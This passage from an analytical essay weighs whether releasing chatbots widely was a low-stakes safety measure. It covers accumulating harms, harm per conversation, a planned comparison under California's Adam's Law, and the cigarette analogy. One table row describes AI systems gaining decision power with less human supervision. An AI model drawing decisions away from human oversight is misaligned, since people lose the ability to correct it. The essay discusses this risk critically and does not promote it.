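| Links between harms | Each stays separate | One makes another harder to correct | Attached users delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by six months |
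| People's influence over decisions | It stays stable | AI systems decide more, with less supervision | Kulveit and colleagues propose measures, such as AI's share of the economy, but no danger level |

A rising total does not by itself show that harm is accumulating, because the number of users has risen too, so the table uses harm per conversation. The evidence on recovery is encouraging, but it comes from adults who were willing to stop, and Character.AI's heaviest users tended to still be heavy users a year later.

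Most duties under Adam's Law begin in California in July 2027, so researchers could compare teenagers there with teenagers in states without such a law. If harm per conversation falls in California and stays down, institutions can still contain the problem. If companies or users find ways around the rules and the harm returns, that would be some evidence for the pessimists. Neither result would show how close society was to collapse, because Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for others to work out.

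### Which versions of the defence survive?

The claim that society could survive the failures of weak chatbots has held up so far. It was always a modest claim, and it would need revising if some of the damage is accumulating.

Mass release may have lowered the risk of catastrophe despite the suffering it caused users, but nobody has shown that it did. The evidence on laboratory tests and on the race makes this trade-off look worse than it did in 2022, but doesn't prove that it was a bad one. Anyone who relies on this defence should say how much they think mass release lowered the risk, and why that reduction outweighs the release's effect on the race.

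Chatbots have plausibly done more good than harm in the US, where economists have measured the benefits. But that would justify selling a useful product even if its developers had learned nothing about safety, so it can't support the claim that releasing chatbots was a safety measure.

Defenders can keep the phrase "low stakes" only by using it to mean that humanity would survive. Many people who heard it probably thought it meant that nothing very bad was likely to happen to them or their children. Under the defenders' definition, cigarettes would also be low stakes, even though they kill more than 7 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization.
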